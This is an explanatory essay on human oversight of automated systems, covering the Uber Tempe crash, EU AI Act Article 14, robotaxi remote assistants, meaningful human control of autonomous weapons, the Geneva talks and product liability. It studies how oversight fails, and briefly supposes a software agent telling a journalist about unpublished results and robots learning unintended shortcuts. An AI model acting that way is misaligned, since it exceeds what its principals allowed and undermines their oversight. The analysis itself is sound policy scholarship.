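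The NTSB cites an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. In its first part, 24 volunteers carried out a tracking task and managed fuel by hand on a computer while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. In a second part, volunteers who only had to monitor the gauges did well. This suggests that Uber made a mistake by giving one operator responsibility for both the road and the tablet, although half-hour laboratory sessions differ greatly from months of night shifts.

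In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long people take to resume driving. The average time in each study ranged from under one second to about 20 seconds, and the overall mean was about 2.7 seconds. People were slower when they had a device in their hands, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

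Drivers take much longer to take over from an automated car when they are in no hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. At that speed, a car travels more than 600 feet in six seconds. The slowest driver took more than 25 seconds.

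According to the NTSB, an attentive operator in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. That is enough time for an average takeover but not for a slow one. The comparison makes the operator's task look easier than it was, because most of these experiments measured responses to a signal, and Uber's system gave its signal 0.2 seconds before impact. Volunteers in a simulator also generally expect something to happen, and someone can put their hands on the wheel quickly without yet understanding what is wrong.

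Human oversight can sometimes work. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people caught errors that automated systems had made. They also describe a method in which a program proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one member, the program uses that answer. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this was more accurate than letting people choose freely. It works because the program refers only specific cases to a person, so nobody has to watch constantly for a failure. It would not have saved Herzberg, however, because the car was traveling at 44 mph and a person would not have had time to choose.

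### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Sterz and colleagues note that this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

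Under the article, the system must enable its supervisors to understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Supervisors must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

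These duties cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well, but they are weaker on self-control. Knowing about automation bias does not eliminate it, and a stop button does not help if the supervisor is no longer paying attention. To enforce Article 14 seriously, an authority would have to ask for evidence that real supervisors still catch the errors they are there to catch after months in the job.

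Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The article does not apply directly to military systems or to cars. Cars come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, and the Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

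### Remote helpers for driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi gets stuck, people elsewhere help it. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about these remote assistants to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's report, all seven companies refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene. The assistants' qualifications and response times varied widely between companies (Carrier Management, 2026).

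Waymo said that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each assistant, so they cannot be watching every car. They advise only when the driving system requests help, and they do not steer or drive, according to a Waymo letter quoted by TechYes. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a response team based in the United States may move a stopped vehicle. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its taxis directly, according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026).

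In Waymo's arrangement, the software decides when to involve a person, and it keeps driving after it gets an answer. This avoids the problem of vigilance, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving normally. But it works only for difficulties that the software detects. Uber's system did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, which would have been too late to request help.

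Remote advice can also cause a mistake. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it the wrong input, according to TechDefused's report on the senator's findings. The assistant has some influence over the car but sees the street only through what the car transmits, and may have only moments to look. If such a mistake killed a child, the assistant could easily become a moral crumple zone, even though the company decides what the assistant sees, how long the assistant has, and whether the car should refuse to pass a school bus regardless of the advice.

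The request rate that the companies withheld would help to show how much control the assistants have. If each request took a minute, Waymo's 70 assistants could handle at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. If requests came near that limit, the assistants would be a regular part of the driving and would make decisions in a hurry. If each car sent one request a week, they would be more like a breakdown service. Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and promised a bill on the location, qualifications and response times of remote assistants.

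### Oversight before the system acts

Some researchers want to move most of the supervisor's work to an earlier stage. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on software agents, which carry out long series of small actions. Its example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, answering some, declining others and arranging meetings. She might as well write the messages herself if she has to approve each one, but if she only reviews a monthly summary, she might find out too late that the agent told a journalist about unpublished results.

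Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda contains rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The proposal draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. People are worst at monitoring, so Baum and colleagues put more weight on the stages before and after it.

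Under this arrangement, the person who sets the agenda is answerable for what the agent does, even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This extends Kiener's earlier account of answerability. The arrangement also lets an investigator trace a mistake by checking whether the agenda left something out, whether the translation into software changed its meaning, whether the agent departed from it, and whether anyone inspected the results properly.

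The rules in Uber's software were a kind of agenda, but a bad one. They left out people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, a hazard that the company mentioned in its own training courses. The rule for alerting the operator took effect far too late. Earlier oversight would therefore have helped only if somebody had done it well, and a written agenda could give its author a false sense of control. But the people who write such rules have weeks to think about pedestrians and can test their answers, while the operator had a few seconds.

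Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that when emergency services use groups of drones, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless the organisation has decided beforehand who is accountable for what. He adds that oversight requirements often reach operators as one more prompt to confirm on a screen. An operator who clicks through dozens of these prompts is formally responsible but has very little control.

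When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also made changes that did not depend on anyone's attention. It left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second delay, and limited its cars to 25 mph. A car at that speed needs about a third of the stopping distance it needs at 44 mph.

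## Meaningful human control and autonomous weapons

After the crash in Tempe, Uber made some changes that helped drivers pay attention and others that worked whether or not they did. Meaningful human control covers both. It is the demand that a system's behaviour stay tied to human reasons and to people who can answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should control decisions to kill and be responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed before anyone had worked out what such control requires.

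Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account of meaningful human control on Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, in which the mechanism behind an act must respond to reasons and be the person's own. When someone acts through a machine, they treat the machine as part of that mechanism. They conclude that a system must meet two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

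### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a man watching the Wimbledon final sees that Federer is about to beat Nadal, and leaves the room. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won. The man comes back, sees Federer win, takes it for this year's match and switches off. Play then resumes, and Federer wins. The man's belief that Federer won is true and well grounded, but he would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so on Nozick's theory he doesn't know who won.

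A person's belief tracks a fact if the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Similarly, a weapon's sensors track the presence of children if they would detect children who were present and would not give a detection if there were none. The weapon must also respond to the commander's reasons by not attacking when its sensors detect children. No sensor is perfect, so people have to decide how reliable the sensors must be.

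A system can do well in tests while tracking the wrong thing. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a program is trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and gets every new picture right. But most of the wolves were standing in snow, and the program has learned to recognise snow, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

The reasons an autonomous system tracks must be human ones, but they don't have to be the operator's. A car that is built not to exceed the speed limit may frustrate its driver while tracking the reasons of the legislators who set the limit.

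### The tracing condition

In the drunk driver case, tracing means basing responsibility for a harm on an earlier choice. The tracing condition instead applies before anything has gone wrong. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

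The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this, but they have had little training and think the weapon is better than it is. Together, they have all the understanding the condition requires, but no individual has it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap. An army could close this gap by training the commanders properly.

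### A car and a loitering weapon

A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes four kinds of reasons that such a car should respond to: moral (such as obeying traffic rules), strategic (getting home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). Baum and colleagues point out that a system can track immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track more distant ones. For example, a car that holds the speed its driver chose as it enters thick fog follows her instruction but does not respond to her wish to get home safely.

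The driver can make up for this by braking, because the condition applies to the car and driver together. She could be the person who understands the system, as the tracing condition requires, but only if she knows what the car fails to notice and accepts that she will have to answer for a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want designers to study whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and suggest drivers may need new training and licences. Engineers can also make the task easier by changing the road. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

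A loitering weapon is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An officer might launch one to attack any armoured vehicle it recognises within ten square miles over the next two hours. The officer wants to destroy enemy vehicles and spare everyone else. To track those reasons, the weapon would have to not attack if the crew surrendered, or if a family took shelter beside the vehicle an hour after the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 could not make such distinctions, and that a robot attacking without supervision in a changing, unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. The same weapon would be more likely to be under such control over an empty desert, with a radio link that let the officer call it off.

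The tracing condition is demanding for autonomous weapons too. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether civilians may be present, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. An official procedure can require commanders to assess all this without ensuring that they are able to.

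Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and ahead of time, but doubt that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons. They therefore leave open the possibility, which Sparrow rejected, that somebody could be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

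They also accept that meaningful human control does not make a weapon's use right. A commander may know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and still use it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. On their account, this attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame.

### Pressing the button

Requiring someone to press a button before a weapon fires does not guarantee that people control it. Suppose a light comes on whenever the software finds a target, and the operator has ten seconds to press the button and always does. If the software mistook a lorry full of farm workers for an army lorry, the light would come on and he would press the button. He would never knowingly kill farm workers, but this makes no difference to what happens, so the tracking condition fails.

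He may also not know what the software tends to mistake for an army lorry, in which case he cannot satisfy the tracing condition. An engineer or a commander might satisfy it instead. If nobody does, the strike meets neither condition, although a person physically caused it.

Acting by reflex is not always a problem. A factory worker who stops a swinging robot arm by reflex is almost always right to stop it, so her reflex reliably matches what she has reason to do. An operator who fires a weapon whenever a light comes on would be comparable only if the light were almost never wrong.

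### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the responsibility gap is at least four different problems. The one Matthias described is the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. For example, a road crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, several software companies and the agencies that license drivers and regulate traffic, none of whom could individually have predicted or prevented it.

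A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program, for example, may be unable to tell her patient why she thinks he is ill. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from the public bodies that make decisions about them. Some American states used private contractors' software to distribute welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the software's mistakes.

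An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or cannot fulfil it. For example, soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that designing for meaningful human control would help with all four responsibility gaps. They apply the tracking condition to the Tempe crash, where the car's behaviour reflected Uber's plan to test unfinished technology on public roads and Arizona's wish to attract technology companies. They therefore think that Uber and Arizona also deserve some blame, at least at first sight, and owe the public an explanation.

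The conditions are most useful against active responsibility gaps, because they require someone able and willing to prevent harm. They cannot close every culpability gap, because a firm whose engineers meet the tracing condition can still have an accident like the one with the mirror. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable.

### Can anyone measure it?

An inspector could not use these conditions alone to decide whether a weapon was under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the answer depends on which reasons are relevant, whose reasons they are, and how much responsiveness is enough. Two inspectors who accept the whole account could therefore examine the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions.

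The word "reasons" can mean either the considerations that actually move a person or the ones that ought to. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers could apply it more easily. Baum and colleagues describe an argument for the second meaning, which is that a system is not under meaningful control if it responds only to whatever happens to move the person in charge. This would reverse the verdict on the commander who makes an unlawful attack, since her weapon does not respond to the reasons she ought to have. The first meaning seems better for deciding whether she is to blame, but the second is better for deciding which weapons to allow, because a standard that a war crime can meet is of little use to a regulator.

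Researchers have tried to make the conditions checkable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) proposed four properties for designers to aim at, including that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Suryana and colleagues (2025) applied the two conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which summarises both studies, the interviews helped locate where the car failed to meet users' expectations and where users followed the rules inconsistently, but the method doesn't produce a score. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) combines measurements of driving with questionnaires to compare two ways of sharing control between driver and car.

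A weakness of questionnaires is that people can feel in control of a machine that would not respond to them in an emergency. Tracking is easier to test. An army could show a weapon thousands of scenes that differ in one relevant respect, such as whether an armoured vehicle is flying a white flag, and count how often its behaviour changes. This would produce an error rate, but only for the differences the testers had thought to include.

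Someone would also have to decide what error rate is acceptable. Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that a society can accept deaths that are nobody's fault if the risk is as low as technically feasible, as it does with bridges. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this encourages people to leave the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe they have done enough. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as negligent treatment.

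### The American standard and the Red Cross position

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the government explained that no single level suits every situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. This makes sense for a ship defending itself against several missiles at once, when a person approving each shot might be too slow to save the crew.

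But "appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful", and in practice the Defense Department decides what it means. The directive is more specific about procedure. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces use them, although the department can waive this review in urgent cases. The reviews could help satisfy the tracing condition, provided the officials understand the weapon and expect to answer for it.

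The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest, as A News reports. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

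That warning does not justify a ban on its own, because an officer can foresee the kind of harm a weapon will do without knowing which target it will hit. The case for a ban is much stronger when a weapon's users cannot estimate how often it will hit civilians, and so cannot judge whether an attack is lawful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a properly trained commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be to blame for the civilians it kills, so such a weapon does not necessarily leave a culpability gap. The ICRC, however, considers blaming the commander afterwards a poor substitute for preventing the deaths.

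### Two more years in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has 128 parties and covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

In September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. These include a description of lethal autonomous weapons based on what a weapon can do, not what its designers intended. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair explained that a weapon fits the description if it chooses its own targets from a class, as the loitering weapon does with armoured vehicles. The chair distinguished these from targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, which the text treats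 differently.

The experts also had to decide when people must exercise control. Their draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked whether this could include control exercised before the weapon selects a target. The September text seems to allow it, since Italy's delegate described the control as direct or indirect. On this point the governments are closer to Roorda than to Asaro.

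A week later, at a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference*, Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but the final one did not, according to the UN's transcript. Mexico and Cuba had similar complaints. The final text still asks for measures to reduce risk, based on the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

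The review conference took place in November. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners had asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A News reported that during the conference the coalition counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, and that 163 had backed negotiations in a UN committee in October.

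The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding agreement, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. On 24 November, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

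### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions. At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He agreed that human control matters, but thought each state should decide what form that control takes. He also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war does. Turkey's delegate said the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

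Other countries had more practical doubts. India did not want rules that would hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. Singapore hopes for binding rules eventually, but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines gives some support to both sides. Most countries joined it even though the United States, Russia and China did not. However, several European countries that border Russia have recently left.

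Existing law is clear enough about a commander who deliberately attacks civilians, but much less clear about how well an officer must understand a weapon before launching it, or how long the weapon may search for targets without supervision. If each state answers these questions for itself, as Russia prefers, an army can set a low standard and say it has complied. Austria's delegate warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. A treaty could set common limits on time, area and types of target, though armies would still have to apply them honestly.

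### The school in Minab

During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had not published any findings about the school by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

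Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

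A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on the school, because many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before. If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, the tracking condition failed even though people made the decision, because they presumably had every reason to spare a school but their information did not show that it was one. Whether the tracing condition also failed depends on whether anyone responsible for the strike knew how old the information was and what the software did with it. The rules under discussion in Geneva might not have applied, since they concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and by Amodei's account people made the final decisions.

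## Compensation through negligence and product liability

Like the families in Minab, people hurt by machines in ordinary life may wait years to learn who was to blame, and some never do. Meanwhile they have hospital bills to pay. The law can help them without settling blame by making a company pay for a defective product, or simply for the harm its machine caused, even if nobody was careless.

### A delivery robot on the pavement

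A delivery robot is carrying groceries along a pavement. It cuts a corner, hits a retired teacher called Ruth and breaks her hip.

If Ruth sues for negligence, she has to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, that this caused her fall, and that her injury was of a foreseeable kind. The duty and the foreseeability of the injury are easy to establish, because anyone who sends robots along pavements knows that they may knock people down. Lack of care is harder to prove, but she would have a good case if the operator had ignored complaints about robots cutting that corner. If the company had tested its robots properly and dealt with every fault it found, she would get no compensation.

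Under product liability, Ruth sues the manufacturer and has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests that Florida's courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. If the robot's software often failed to recognise people with walking sticks, Ruth might meet either test, though in Florida she would need an expert witness to explain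 the defect.

Product liability is only partly strict, although lawyers usually call it strict. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the costs and benefits of a design much as it would weigh those of a precaution in a negligence case. The main difference is that the court judges the robot instead of the people who built it. Manufacturers also don't have to make products that can never hurt anyone. If a falling branch had made a well-designed robot swerve into Ruth, she would probably lose her case.

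Ruth would win even that case under full strict liability, where she only has to prove that the robot injured her and what the injury cost. Many legal systems already apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. A legislature that wanted this rule for robots would still have to decide whether the operator or the manufacturer pays, and whether Ruth gets less if she was looking at her phone.

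### A precaution that outsiders cannot see

The choice of rule also affects how safe companies make their robots. Suppose the manufacturer could improve the software that predicts where pedestrians will walk. The work would cost $40,000 a year and would reduce the expected annual harm from its robots from $100,000 to $40,000. Nobody outside the company would know whether it had done the work.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
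|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 40 |
| Expected harm | 100 | 40 |
| Total cost to everyone | 100 | 80 |
| What the firm pays under strict liability | 100 | 80 |
| What the firm pays if courts judge only visible care | 0 | 40 |

A strictly liable firm improves the software, because it then pays 80 instead of 100. If the firm is liable only for negligence, and the court can check the robot's lights, top speed and test certificates but not the quality of its predictions, the firm pays no damages as long as the features the court can check are in order. It therefore saves 40 by not improving the software, and its victims bear the whole loss of 100.

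If the court could see everything the firm did, negligence would work just as well here as strict liability. Refusing to spend 40 on software that prevents 60 of harm would be careless, and the firm would rather pay for the software than pay damages. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where outsiders can learn least about what a firm did. Learned software seems to fit this description quite well, since an important precaution may be a decision to collect more examples of people with walking sticks, and nobody could discover that decision by taking a robot apart.

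Strict liability gives the firm this incentive only if the firm compensates its victims. If they recovered only half their losses, the firm would pay 50 without the precaution and 60 with it (40 for the software and 20 in damages), so it would not take the precaution. With these numbers, the firm has to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm before the precaution saves it money. Some people with minor injuries never make a claim, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays for a serious injury. Compulsory insurance would protect the victims of a bankrupt company, but it would reward the precaution only if the insurer could tell which firms had taken it or adjusted each firm's premiums to its claims.

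Liability rules also affect how many robots there are. The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in 1980. Even with the better software, the robots cause 40 of harm, which the victims bear under negligence if the firm is careful. Suppose deliveries earn the firm 60 a year before it pays for the software or any damages. Under negligence, it pays 40 for the software, keeps 20 and stays in business. Under strict liability, it would also pay 40 in damages, lose 20 and stop. If the deliveries have no value to anyone beyond that 60, stopping is the better result, because the software and the harm together cost 80.

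### Shavell's proposal for driverless cars

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) examines a further problem, which arises when two driverless cars crash. If the cars come from different makers and the people in each car suffer losses of 50, each maker might pay for the losses in the other car under ordinary strict liability. A maker that could have prevented the crash by spending 60 would then have had no financial reason to do so, because it would pay only 50 of the total losses of 100.

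Shavell proposes strict liability with damages paid to the state instead of the victims. Each side can then face the full cost of the crash. If that cost is 100, a maker that could prevent the crash for 60 would do so. If both sides paid 100 to the victims, the victims would receive twice what they had lost, which would give people a reason to exaggerate their injuries or even stage crashes. Under Shavell's proposal, victims would rely on insurance for their own losses.

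This is a neat solution for a world in which nearly every car drives itself, but it would be hard to explain to victims why the treasury receives the damages. Victims would also have less reason to report a crash, so the state would have to find out some other way, perhaps from the cars' records. The problem the proposal addresses disappears when both cars come from the same company, because that company bears all the losses under ordinary strict liability. The proposal would do little for Ruth, because she was on foot when she encountered the robot.

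### Can strict liability slow down safer machines?

Under strict liability, the operator of a fleet of safer cars can pay more for crashes than human drivers would. The imaginary fleet has 10 serious crashes in 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had 20, and each crash costs 2 million dollars. If the fleet's operator is liable for every crash, it pays 20 million dollars. If human drivers pay only when they are at fault, and courts find fault in 8 of their 20 crashes, they pay 16 million. Because the operator pays more despite halving the number of crashes, it might reasonably delay its cars for a few years, and people would die in crashes that the cars could have prevented.

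One solution is to make human drivers strictly liable too, since they would then pay 40 million dollars for the same distance, but few governments are likely to do that. The objection is much weaker, though, for a machine that is far safer than people. At Waymo's recorded rate, a fleet would have about one crash with a serious injury or death in 100 million miles, and would pay about 2 million dollars for it. Strict liability therefore mostly discourages machines that are only slightly safer than the people they replace. This could still be a loss if those machines would have improved quickly once in use.

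### New European rules

The European Union has had a directive on product liability since 1985, but it was not clear whether software counted as a product. The EU settled this in 2024 by adopting a new directive. It covers software, including updates, and AI, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so for some years robots in use at the same time may come under different rules.

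The directive treats software the same whether it comes inside a robot or over the internet. Ruth could sue the company that supplied the robot's navigation program as well as the robot's manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who shares code does not count as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess this, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This almost directly rejects the defence that Matthias accepted from his lift manufacturer, that the lift had changed its own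 settings. The executive who missed his meeting would still receive no compensation, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update the product needed to stay safe.

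#### Disclosure and presumptions

Ruth still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive helps her in two ways. First, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. Disclosure could reveal the hidden precaution in the calculation above, for example if an engineer had written a memo recommending it.

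Second, the court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. Driving in circles before hitting Ruth would be an obvious malfunction for a robot. If she has established a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

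A further presumption applies in complicated cases. If Ruth would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, she has to show only that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. How much the presumption for complicated cases will help depends on how courts interpret "likely". It may change very little in countries where claimants ordinarily have to show that something is more likely than not, but it should help more where judges expect something closer to certainty.

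#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on sale or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The standard is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the defect. Member states may remove this defence for some types of product if they can justify doing so.

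It is unclear how the defence will apply to machines that learn. A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered in advance that its robot would learn to cut corners. Ruth's lawyer could reply that engineers have known for decades that learning systems find unintended shortcuts, so the manufacturer should have limited what the robot could learn near people. The reply seems better, because otherwise the defence would excuse manufacturers for much of the unexpected behaviour that, under the preamble, they should pay for. But the directive does not define how specific the missing knowledge must be, so courts will have to choose between broad and narrow descriptions, much as the judges did in *Hughes*.

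### Claims against users, and the British proposals

The new directive does not help people who want to sue a careless user. Suppose Ruth's robot had no defect, but a shop sent it out on an icy day against the manufacturer's instructions. She would have to sue the shop for negligence under national law.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims like this. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect lawmakers to agree. Victims of careless users therefore still depend on rules that differ from country to country. So do people whose losses the product directive does not cover, such as job applicants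 whom a program unfairly rejected.

Britain has not yet updated its law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, people can claim for injuries from defective products without proving fault, but the Act was written for physical goods. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, asked in the *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) for its review whether the definition of a product should include software. It published its provisional answers on 8 October 2026.

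The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes a definition of a product that would include software and AI systems, even when customers download them, as well as design features of social media platforms. Online marketplaces could become liable for some products. The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. It would also introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The few reported cases under the current Act suggest that claimants struggle to prove defects and causation in complex technical disputes.

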